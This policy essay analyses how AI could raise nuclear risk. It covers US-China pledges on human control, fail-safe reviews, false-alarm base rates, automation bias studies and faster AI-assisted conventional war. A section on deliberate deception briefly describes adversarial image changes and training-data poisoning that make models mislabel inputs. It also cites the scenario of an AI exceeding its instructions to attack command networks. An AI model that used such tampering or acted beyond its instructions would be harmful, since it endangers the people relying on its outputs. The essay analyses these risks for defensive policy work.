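The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended on May 22 without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, so its contribution to this subject was the national reports that governments submitted beforehand. On December 4, the 75 states that have ratified a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons closed their own conference by calling for human control of the weapons, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. The nuclear powers did not attend.

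The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it lapsed. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI only as a general area for cooperation, and nothing had followed by May 2026, CNAS (2026) reported before the leaders met again. It urged Trump to reaffirm human control and to move talks about AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts who could deal with the details. The two leaders agreed in Beijing that month to start a new intergovernmental dialogue, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

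In September the White House said that a U.S.-China "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

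Then in November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay in the loop on major military decisions involving AI. The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement because it is not limited to nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side explained how it would work.

### The information behind the decision

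The main objection to all these pledges is that they protect only the last step of a long process. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, makes this case in the most detail in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). He welcomes the Biden-Xi statement and agrees that only humans should authorize a launch, but he thinks this is the easy part, since everyone understands the danger of automated launch and a government can simply forbid it. He worries that AI used elsewhere will give leaders false confidence in what they know.

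He notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and that far more ordinary sensors, intelligence tools and networks feed into them or could. An error in one can pass to the next. For instance, an image-recognition model might mistake trucks for mobile missile launchers. An analyst might then use a language model to summarize the day's reports, and the summary might reach the officers who brief the president. By then the mistake would look like an established fact, and the officers and the president might not know that AI had played any part in it. An adversary could also plant an error, for example with a faked recording of a leader.

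Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or formal nuclear decision-making. But he thought AI's spread into neighboring systems was "all but certain", and a promise about the launch decision does not cover those systems. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative doubted that anyone could define meaningful control when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when events move so fast that they have to. The organization's earlier *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* describes the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient.

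Presidents have always relied on summaries rather than raw data, and the people who write them make mistakes and have opinions of their own. The mere presence of AI between the data and the president is therefore not a failure of control. But a president can ask a human analyst how sure she is and why, and several analysts with different training are less likely to make the same mistake than several offices using the same model. The objection to AI is therefore strongest where it replaces independent checks, and fairly weak where it adds another one.

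The promises by Britain, France and the United States partly answer Shanahan, because they cover "informing" decisions as well as executing them. He observes that the three countries' 2022 working paper never mentions AI, so it offers little guidance on what a human must check when software supplies the information.

### Whether anyone could check

The other big objection is that no government can tell whether another is keeping its word. Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors or satellites can count, such as missiles and silos. An automatic launch mode would be software, and the same computers could run with or without it. Engineers could switch it back on after the inspectors left. A thorough inspection would also show a rival how the command system works and where it is weak, which no nuclear-armed state is likely to allow. Lawfare cited the difficulty of verification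 and the lack of trust as reasons to expect slow progress between the United States and China.

Some promises would be easier to check than others. A government could show visitors that a launch still requires two officers to turn keys. It would have a far harder time proving that no language model had shaped the briefing that led to the order. Outsiders would therefore be least able to verify the pledges that best address Shanahan's concern.

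An unverifiable pledge will do little to stop a government that badly wants an automated system. But leaders have their own reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves, and a state that automates secretly gives up the deterrent effect of doing so openly. Even so, a government may build such a system in secret, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter. A pledge can still help at home by giving officers and legislators something to cite when a contractor or commander proposes more automation.

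Several analysts want governments to work on the problem anyway. A 2025 proposal in Breaking Defense would have Trump and Xi extend the 2024 agreement to other nuclear powers and have their officials work out implementation and verification. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* calls for internationally verifiable commitments on military AI. Perry World House thinks people often exaggerate the obstacles. AI changes quickly, but armed forces adopt it slowly, so an agreement made now would apply to systems that take years to settle. And because companies develop much of the technology, some standards and tests for it are already public, and negotiators could refer to those more easily than to classified programs.

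### Operational standards

Most proposed remedies try to turn the general principle into workable rules. Su and Chernavskikh (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, suggest that governments specify how much human control they require and draw red lines for how much AI, and what types, they allow in nuclear and related systems. Such a rule might permit software that predicts equipment failures but forbid software that ranks strike options during an attack.

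Shanahan's own remedies concern information. He wants:

- officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options;
- studies that map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, from the most likely routes to the most dangerous, and share the results with senior leaders;
- "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a system fail, to test it before a crisis does;
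- restrictions or outright bans where the combined effects turn out to be too dangerous.

Disclosing the use of AI would help the president who reads only a summary, but mainly if advisers have time to act on it. Shanahan warns that in a real crisis nobody may have time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. A label saying that AI wrote a paragraph also does not show whether the paragraph is right. The mapping therefore has to come first, although Shanahan concedes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a crisis, so even good studies would miss things.

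The system's default action matters most when an officer has only two minutes to decide. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead toward nuclear escalation. It also recommends that nuclear-armed states give up plans that depend on prompt retaliation. Giving up those plans would help the officer more than any rule about software, because a mistaken alert is less dangerous when nobody has to respond within minutes. It is also a much larger request, because it reopens the old dispute about whether prompt options strengthen deterrence.

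### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use as unlikely as possible. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to hold reviews that take AI into account.

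It argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before using it. With machine learning, all three assumptions may fail. The people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. A review would therefore need people from both groups, and would first have to find out where AI is already in use.

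These reviews are attractive because a government can examine its own systems without a treaty, foreign inspectors or trust in its rivals, and it benefits even if those rivals do nothing. However, outsiders cannot check the results. The reviewers also need independence and access to secret systems, which would be hard to secure in an authoritarian state. The idea has nevertheless gained support beyond specialists. Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Rome Declaration* (2026) in July, and the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* lists fail-safe reviews among its practical demands, along with longer decision times and better crisis communications.

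### The US-China proposals of September 2026

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for their governments. Both are participants in a long-running unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes what each recommended.

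Sisson's proposal addresses a danger that the official pledges do not mention. An AI system might attack a rival country's nuclear command network because it malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or had been hacked. That country might have minutes to judge whether the other government had ordered the attack. Sisson would therefore give humans sole authority to start any AI-enabled cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

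Jiang proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. That risk exists in the 2024 statement and is greater in the Shenzhen one.

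Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental or unauthorized, or that it was still investigating. The other government would have to believe the explanation, though, and a government that had ordered an attack would have every reason to give the same one.

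Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals, and both are wary of limits that could slow their own development of AI. The incident channel they agreed to later that month resembles Jiang's hotline, though it is not necessarily a military one. Calls on it may also go unanswered, as they have on the existing crisis line. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon that had flown over the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days.

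## False warnings and trust in machine advice

A promise to keep humans in control is worth little if those humans believe a machine that is wrong. The argument that this could lead to nuclear war has three premises:

- An AI system used for warning or intelligence will sometimes be wrong, especially in conditions unlike its training data, and a nuclear crisis is such a condition.
- The people who are supposed to check its output will accept the mistake.
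- A leader will act on it before anyone corrects it.

All three have to hold in the same event. Early warning systems produced serious false alarms long before machine learning, and in the best-known cases people caught the mistake at the second step.

### Three false alarms

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computers. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar stations, which reported that their sensors were detecting no missiles, and the alarm was over within minutes.

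On June 3, 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command again showed incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. This time the numbers kept changing and did not match those at the Pentagon. Officers noticed the mismatch and saw that the sensors had found no attack. A faulty computer chip, worth less than a dollar, was putting twos in place of zeros in the messages that reported how many missiles the sensors had detected. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

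The third alarm came in September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, recounts how the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, decided it was probably a false alarm and did not report an attack. He thought it unlikely that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was largely untested. It had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following protocol.

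In both American cases the computers failed but the sensors worked, so officers could check the warnings against the sensors. Petrov had to doubt the satellites themselves, before radar could confirm or refute their warning. He relied on his own idea of what a real attack would look like, which did not come from the infrared data.

These cases show that people can catch false alarms, but not how reliably they do so. Missing one might have led to nuclear war, so we could hardly expect to find such a failure in the historical record.

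### How far to believe an alarm

Even an excellent sensor can give mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. As an invented example, suppose a sensor detects 99.9% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000, and the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. Over ten million days, the sensor would detect nearly all of the 100 expected attacks and give about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 9% of its roughly 1,100 alarms would be real.

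Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 100. Ten million days like that would include 100,000 attacks and about 990 false alarms, so about 99% of alarms would be real. The sensor has not changed. The only difference is the chance of attack before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior. If *p* is the prior, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

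*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Nobody knows the true value of *p* in a real crisis, so leaders rely on their own estimates. If they think the chance of attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000, they will be 99% sure an alarm is real when the chance is only 9%. This is why the same fault is more dangerous in a crisis, when the alarm confirms what officers already fear, than in a calm year, when they expect an error and look for one. Even if leaders estimate *p* correctly, false alarms will still happen occasionally, and everyone will have good reason to believe them.

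The result also depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. With detection fixed at 99.9%, the chance that an alarm is real would be:

| Chance of attack that day | False alarm on 1 quiet day in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

A crisis may well move a country to the right as well as down in this table. Rivals disperse their missiles, hold exercises and perhaps fire conventional rockets, which all create more signals that a warning system could misinterpret.

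A second sensor helps a great deal. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent. If the first sensor gives an alarm in a crisis and the second detects nothing, the chance of a real attack falls from 99% to about 9%. However, the second sensor must have had time to detect the missiles, and ground radar may not detect them for the first ten minutes or more. The errors must also be independent, which they were not in 1979, when several command centers showed the same attack because they were all receiving the same bad data.

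### Why nobody knows how often the AI would be wrong

The example assumes known error rates, but nobody could measure them properly for a real system. Ten thousand days is more than 27 years, so engineers would have to wait decades to see whether a system gave only one false alarm in that time. They can test it on recorded data and simulated attacks, but a simulation contains only what its designers thought of. Nobody can check the 99.9% figure against real missile attacks, because there has never been one of this kind.

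Machine learning makes this harder because a system that does well on inputs resembling its training data can fail on unfamiliar ones. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* calls this weakness brittleness. Messmer adds that a system trained on other crises would be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one, because a nuclear crisis depends on the history and strategic culture of the countries involved.

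This argument is stronger for some tasks than others. The physics of a rocket plume is the same in a crisis as in peacetime, and armed forces have recorded plenty of test launches. A system that only has to recognize plumes may therefore do well, but one that also has to interpret troop movements and official statements would have far fewer examples to learn from.

A confidence score could still mislead a commander. A score of "90%" might mean that the signal closely resembles a missile launch, or that an attack is 90% likely once the software has taken political tension into account. If the score already includes the tension, a commander who becomes more certain because of it has counted it twice. The score may also be too high. The Arms Control Association warns that AI systems are well known for projecting confidence when they are wrong.

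### Whether people accept the mistake

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. The opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when it deserves trust, is called algorithm aversion. Both have killed people. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, with three deaths, even though human operators were in the loop. A faulty automated identification contributed to these accidents, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. But in 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after the crew rejected their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

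*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on trust in machine advice in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only urban adults. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

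After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden. They had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

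Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. After advice from AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people with no experience distrust AI, people with a little overestimate it, and people with a lot know when to check it. Confidence also mattered. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

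When the adviser was well tested, people changed their answers most often for a human analyst, but when it was still in testing, they did so more often for the AI.

These percentages measure how much advice influences people, not how often it misleads them, since changing an answer after correct advice is sensible. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. An officer looking at a missile alert usually sees the machine's answer first and may never form an independent one, so the experiment could understate the problem. It could also overstate the problem, because the participants had no training and nothing at stake.

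Kahn and colleagues dealt with part of this by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Defense One (2026) reports that the cadets were less than half as likely to follow mistaken advice and scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this but say they cannot prove it. Timing could also explain some of the difference, because the public took the test at least two years earlier, when far fewer people had used chatbots.

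Trained soldiers may instead trust machine advice too little. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding features that explained the system's recommendations reduced the aversion. That helps if the recommendation is right, but a convincing explanation could also lead soldiers to accept a wrong one.

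So the second premise is too strong if it means that people generally believe machines. The evidence on military personnel mostly suggests that they don't. But that evidence comes from tasks like identifying aircraft and choosing targets, and nuclear warning differs from these in at least two ways.

First, caution means different things in the two situations. A soldier who doubts a targeting system can hold fire and avoid killing civilians, but an officer who doubts a missile warning may think that the country would lose its missiles and leaders if they were wrong. High stakes made the Israeli participants more skeptical, but might make a warning officer less so.

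The second is how rarely the system fails. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A good warning system might give no false alarms during an officer's career, so the officer would have no practice at doubting it. Petrov doubted his system partly because it was new.

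The experiments also tested people individually, whereas a nuclear warning passes through a series of conference calls. A colleague might point out an error, or everyone might assume that somebody else had checked. The European Leadership Network (2026) held a workshop using a prototype simulation of a nuclear crisis, with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs. Participants reflected on how group dynamics and machine outputs affect judgment. Their reflections are useful for finding problems but do not measure how often those problems occur.

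### Deliberate deception

The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were accidents. An enemy or a third party could also cause one on purpose, and could do so at several points:

- **The sensor.** "Spoofing" means sending a sensor a false signal. For example, a transmitter can record a radar's pulses and send back altered copies, so that the screen shows an object that is not there.
- **The network.** An intruder could change the data between the sensor and the display, which is roughly where the two American faults occurred.
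- **The model.** Researchers have found that small changes to an image, which a person might not even notice, can make image-recognition software mislabel it. An attacker might also tamper with the training data so that the software learns a wrong pattern.
- **The people.** Generative AI can produce a satellite photograph of missiles leaving their base, or a video of a leader announcing an attack. Such a fake could reach officials through the news or social media without touching any military system.

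Leaders can fall for much cruder fakes. In December 2016 a made-up news story claimed that Israel had threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defense minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Nothing came of it, and no AI was involved. AI makes fakes easier to make and more convincing, and it lets someone produce many that appear to confirm one another.

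Deception undermines the reasoning in the base-rate example. Unlike an accident, a deception can be timed for a day when leaders already expect an attack. A deceiver can also try to fool two sensors at once, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if errors were random. Such deception is hard against infrared satellites and ground radar, but much easier against images and intercepted messages that one program combines into a single assessment.

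It is less clear who would want to fake a nuclear attack. A nuclear-armed rival would risk causing a real strike on itself, and would normally have more reason to hide an attack than to invent one. A terrorist group, or a country hoping two of its enemies would fight each other, has a stronger motive but probably less ability to get into military systems, so fabricated images are the more realistic method for them.

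### From a false report to a decision

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. According to anonymous sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), the military was preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and aircraft already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report.

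An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the findings as a standard intelligence report, the kind that officers trust, and sent it out. One source told Lillis and Cohen that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to their request for comment. Officials called off the operation once they discovered the error, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

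If the account is accurate, this is the best evidence so far for the argument as a whole, because a single AI error got past the analyst and nearly led to armed action against a nuclear-armed state. It also resembles the chain of unnoticed errors that Shanahan warned about a year earlier. But boarding a ship is far less serious than nuclear war, and someone did eventually check, which they had time to do because ships move slowly. Agahi points to a case from the same war in which nobody caught the problem in time: the bombing of a primary school in Minab on February 28, with a death toll above 150. Agahi presents it as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them.

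Correct information can lead to a bad decision too, as the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Their 2026 article, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, starts from weaknesses of human judgment that have nothing to do with machines. One is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims, so a million deaths can register as little more than a figure. Another is limited attention, which means an immediate goal such as saving troops can crowd out remote consequences such as famine.

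*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports evidence from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a major city could end sooner, with no further American troop deaths. Each participant was given only one of two civilian death tolls for the strike. Of those told it would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred the strike to continuing the war, compared with 27.6% of those told it would kill 2 million.

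Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but the share who supported using either one rose to 40%. Most of that 40% chose the strike that would kill 100,000, which looked moderate by comparison.

Slovic and Lin conclude that accurate information is not enough, because these participants had explicit casualty figures and still gave them too little weight. AI adds to the pressure by delivering warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can absorb them. In one hypothetical case, an AI system correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads this as possible preparation for an attack. Improving the system's accuracy would not help, since the detection was already correct. Slovic and Lin want institutional guardrails that protect leaders from their own worst impulses.

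The experiment did not involve AI, and its subjects were members of the public answering a survey, not a president with advisers. It therefore supports the claim about human judgment much better than the claim that AI makes that judgment worse. But the comparison effect is directly relevant to AI. If software generates the list of strike options, adding an even worse option could make a terrible one look reasonable, even if every casualty estimate on the list is correct. A human planner could produce the same effect, but software can generate many more options in the time available.

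### The case for AI in early warning

The same reasoning about base rates also supports using AI. If better software cut false alarms from one quiet day in 10,000 to one in 100,000, the chance that a peacetime alarm was real would rise from 9% to about 50%. More importantly, people would have a tenth as many false alarms to misjudge. Agahi describes tools meant to reduce false alarms by filtering out false missile tracks and detecting faulty sensors.

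Software that combines sensor data better could also help leaders wait. Like Vaddi, Messmer thinks faster analysis could give them more time to de-escalate. In the crisis example, evidence from a second sensor lowered the chance of attack from 99% to 9%. If software could provide that evidence a few minutes earlier by combining weak signals, it might do more to prevent an accidental war than any pledge about human control.

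The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a February 2026 roundtable. Participants thought that using AI to integrate early-warning data might increase the risk of accidental error, but that AI could also improve the processing of surveillance data. One panelist added that slowness is valuable in itself, because diplomacy through human channels gives governments time to show restraint. The time that software saves will reduce the danger only if leaders use it for diplomacy and restraint, and military competition may push them to respond faster instead.

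Past false alarms give limited support to the case for AI. Keeping test data off the live system would have prevented the 1979 alarm, and ordinary error checking could have caught the bad numbers in 1980. Neither fix requires machine learning. A trained model might have recognized sunlight on clouds in 1983, but only if its training data had included something similar, which it may not have because the satellites were new.

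People may trust a more accurate system more, and so be less likely to catch its remaining mistakes. If false alarms become ten times rarer, the overall danger still falls as long as leaders are less than ten times as likely to act on each one. A tenfold increase seems unlikely where officers must still confirm an attack with a separate sensor. It seems more likely if one AI system combines all the sensors and gives leaders a single answer.

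This suggests using AI mainly to raise doubts about attack warnings. Software could flag a broken sensor or a mismatch between a reported attack and the radar data, but humans would still need independent evidence before treating an attack as real. Such a system might sometimes cast doubt on a genuine warning. That mistake would be less dangerous for a country with submarines safely at sea than for one that keeps most of its weapons in silos.

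## Faster conventional war and less time to decide

A nuclear war could also start with every sensor working properly. The missiles detected would be real but conventional, and the danger would come from what they hit and how little time the other side had to work out why those targets were attacked. AI could contribute to this danger even if no nuclear force used it.

### From an air campaign to a nuclear alert

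Suppose the United States and China are fighting over Taiwan. American commanders use software that merges satellite, drone and radar data, ranks targets by the threat they pose to American ships, and matches each one to a unit that can strike it. The list therefore includes missile launchers, radars and command posts. Within days, American forces are hitting hundreds of sites a day.

Some of those also serve China's nuclear forces. Some Chinese missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and an analyst looking at a launcher may not be able to tell which is loaded. Specialists call this overlap entanglement, and SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer give examples from other countries. Russia's Iskander launchers fire both kinds of warhead. The United States uses nuclear-capable bombers against ships, and the satellites that watch for a nuclear attack can also trigger its missile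 defenses.

In one night, China loses two radars, a communications hub and a group of launchers. A country preparing a nuclear first strike would attack much the same targets. Chinese leaders, who might not believe an American assurance that the strikes were purely conventional, disperse their remaining launchers and fit nuclear warheads to some of them. American satellites detect this, so the US government has real evidence that China is preparing to use nuclear weapons. Each government has misjudged the other's intentions even though neither has received false data.

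None of this requires AI, and analysts worried about entanglement before armies had such software. But AI speeds up attacks, so a commander may destroy many shared systems before anyone notices the pattern. Software also cannot avoid a hub that carries nuclear orders unless its data include what the hub does. Planners could put such sites on a no-strike list, but countries try to hide from their enemies which sites these are.

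The separation between conventional and nuclear war may be weakening inside military organizations too. In 2024 the head of US Strategic Command saw potential in AI for "more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities", according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports that experts find it increasingly hard to keep nuclear and conventional targeting decisions apart.

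The war in Ukraine has tested part of this chain. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, which are part of Russia's nuclear forces. Russia has not used nuclear weapons, even though its 2024 nuclear doctrine put more emphasis on air attacks, including by drones, as grounds for doing so. This is some evidence that a nuclear power can suffer such strikes without nuclear retaliation. However, Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had little reason to mistake the strikes for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. It might judge the same damage differently if American missiles had caused it.

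The time available also depends on how each country keeps its weapons. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes of a warning. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them longer to discover a misunderstanding. They have less of this extra time once a crisis leads them to put the warheads on the launchers, as in the example.

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment describes another way AI could lead to nuclear war, without any misunderstanding. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) quotes his argument that if AI let the United States quickly win a war over Taiwan, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. Better no-strike lists would not relieve that pressure, because it comes from losing the war.

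### The minutes in a missile attack

Decision-time compression means that leaders have less time between learning of a possible attack and having to act. For a leader who wants to launch before the first warhead lands, the time available is roughly:

time to decide = flight time − time before detection − time to assess and brief − time to carry out the order

On Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, this is about seven minutes, with about ten more to send the order and launch the missiles, including any safety margin.

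The table compares this with a hypothetical weapon that has the same flight time but that sensors don't detect until ten minutes before impact. It assumes officers take as long as they do in Blair's timeline.

| Event | Ballistic missile detected at launch | Weapon detected late |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | Minute 1 | Minute 17 |
| Warning teams give their assessment | Minute 4 | Minute 20 |
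| President's briefing starts | Minute 9 or 10 | Minute 25 or 26 |
| Seven minutes of deliberation would end | About minute 17 | About minute 33 |
| First impact | Minute 27 | Minute 27 |

The second weapon would land before the president had finished deliberating, even though it flies no faster. Officers could shorten the procedure, for example by calling the president before they had assessed the warning. That would save a few minutes but remove one of the steps at which people catch false alarms.

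Singer argues in his AI Frontiers article that hypersonic weapons cut the time leaders have to verify an attack and weigh a response from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. His examples are Russia's Avangard, China's DF-27 and America's Dark Eagle. All three are boost-glide weapons, in which a rocket lifts a glider that then maneuvers toward its target. He acknowledges that they are not much faster than intercontinental ballistic missiles and says leaders lose the time because sensors detect them later.

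This overstates the change. Fifteen to 30 minutes is roughly the flight time of submarine-launched and land-based missiles, and leaders cannot spend all of it deciding. Blair estimates that a president facing ordinary ballistic missiles already has less than 10 minutes to deliberate.

A boost-glide weapon also starts on a rocket, and infrared satellites can detect the plume. Ground radar detects the glider later than it would a ballistic warhead, because the glider flies lower and the curve of the Earth hides it for longer. Leaders would still learn of the launch early, but they would wait longer for a second sensor to confirm it and might not know where the glider was heading. Some of the lost time Singer describes is therefore time in which leaders have a warning but can't be sure of it, and a president might have to choose between acting on one sensor and waiting until it was too late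 to launch.

His figure is more plausible for weapons fired from close range and for cruise missiles that fly low and produce no large rocket plume after launch, such as Lowther and McGiffin's six-minute hypersonic cruise missile. But an ordinary missile fired from nearby also leaves only minutes to decide, as Indian and Pakistani leaders have known for decades.

AI is responsible for only a small part of this. Singer says that AI-enabled control and navigation let gliders maneuver around sensors and defenses. Better guidance may help, but a glider evades radar mainly by flying low, which depends on its shape, heat shielding and rocket. Russia declared Avangard operational in 2019, before the current boom in military AI. A treaty limiting such weapons could give leaders more time, as Singer hopes, but it would restrict missiles rather than AI.

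Software could cut decision time more directly by choosing which weapon to fire. Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute imagines the United States trying to destroy a Chinese target with a long-range conventional missile. The launch fails, and an AI battle-management system reassigns the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. Herzog says this could cut the time China has to judge whether it is under nuclear attack from minutes to seconds. Seconds is probably too low, since even a short flight usually takes a minute or more. But the software would have made a sensible military choice without accounting for how the launch would look to China.

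### Flash wars

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9% of its value within minutes and recovered most of it in under an hour. Many people blame automated trading programs that reacted to one another faster than people could follow. In his book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, uses this "flash crash" to describe how two militaries might end up in what people call a "flash war". One side's automated defenses fire at an apparent threat, the other side's respond, and a battle begins before either government has decided to fight.

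The comparison fits systems that nobody has tested together well. Rival trading firms hide their programs from each other, and rival armed forces have even stronger reasons to. Singer expects that opposing military AI systems will first meet in a live confrontation, where miscalculation is almost certain.

The comparison with trading programs works less well for nuclear weapons. Those programs had authority to trade, but in every known arrangement a human must still order a nuclear launch. A flash war could therefore leave leaders facing a conventional battle they never ordered, but they would still have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Physical limits also slow fighting down. A trading program can react in a fraction of a second, while ships, aircraft and missiles take time to travel, and forces eventually run out of ammunition. Cyberattacks are the main exception to these limits.

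The analogy is too optimistic in another respect. An exchange can halt trading for everyone and cancel some of the trades. No comparable authority can halt a war, and a government that has lost a ship with its crew can't get them back, even if both sides agree that the fighting was a mistake. Its public may then demand retaliation for something that neither government intended.

### The 2026 war with Iran

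The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The war provides the most public evidence so far of how AI affects the pace of an air campaign. American forces used the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources into one picture. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven identified targets, found the unit best placed to strike each one, and suggested weapons and routes. Maven incorporated Claude, Anthropic's language model, which helped generate and rank target lists.

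Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the whole period. These averages do not show how long anyone spent reviewing a target, since many teams worked at once and some targets were probably chosen before the war.

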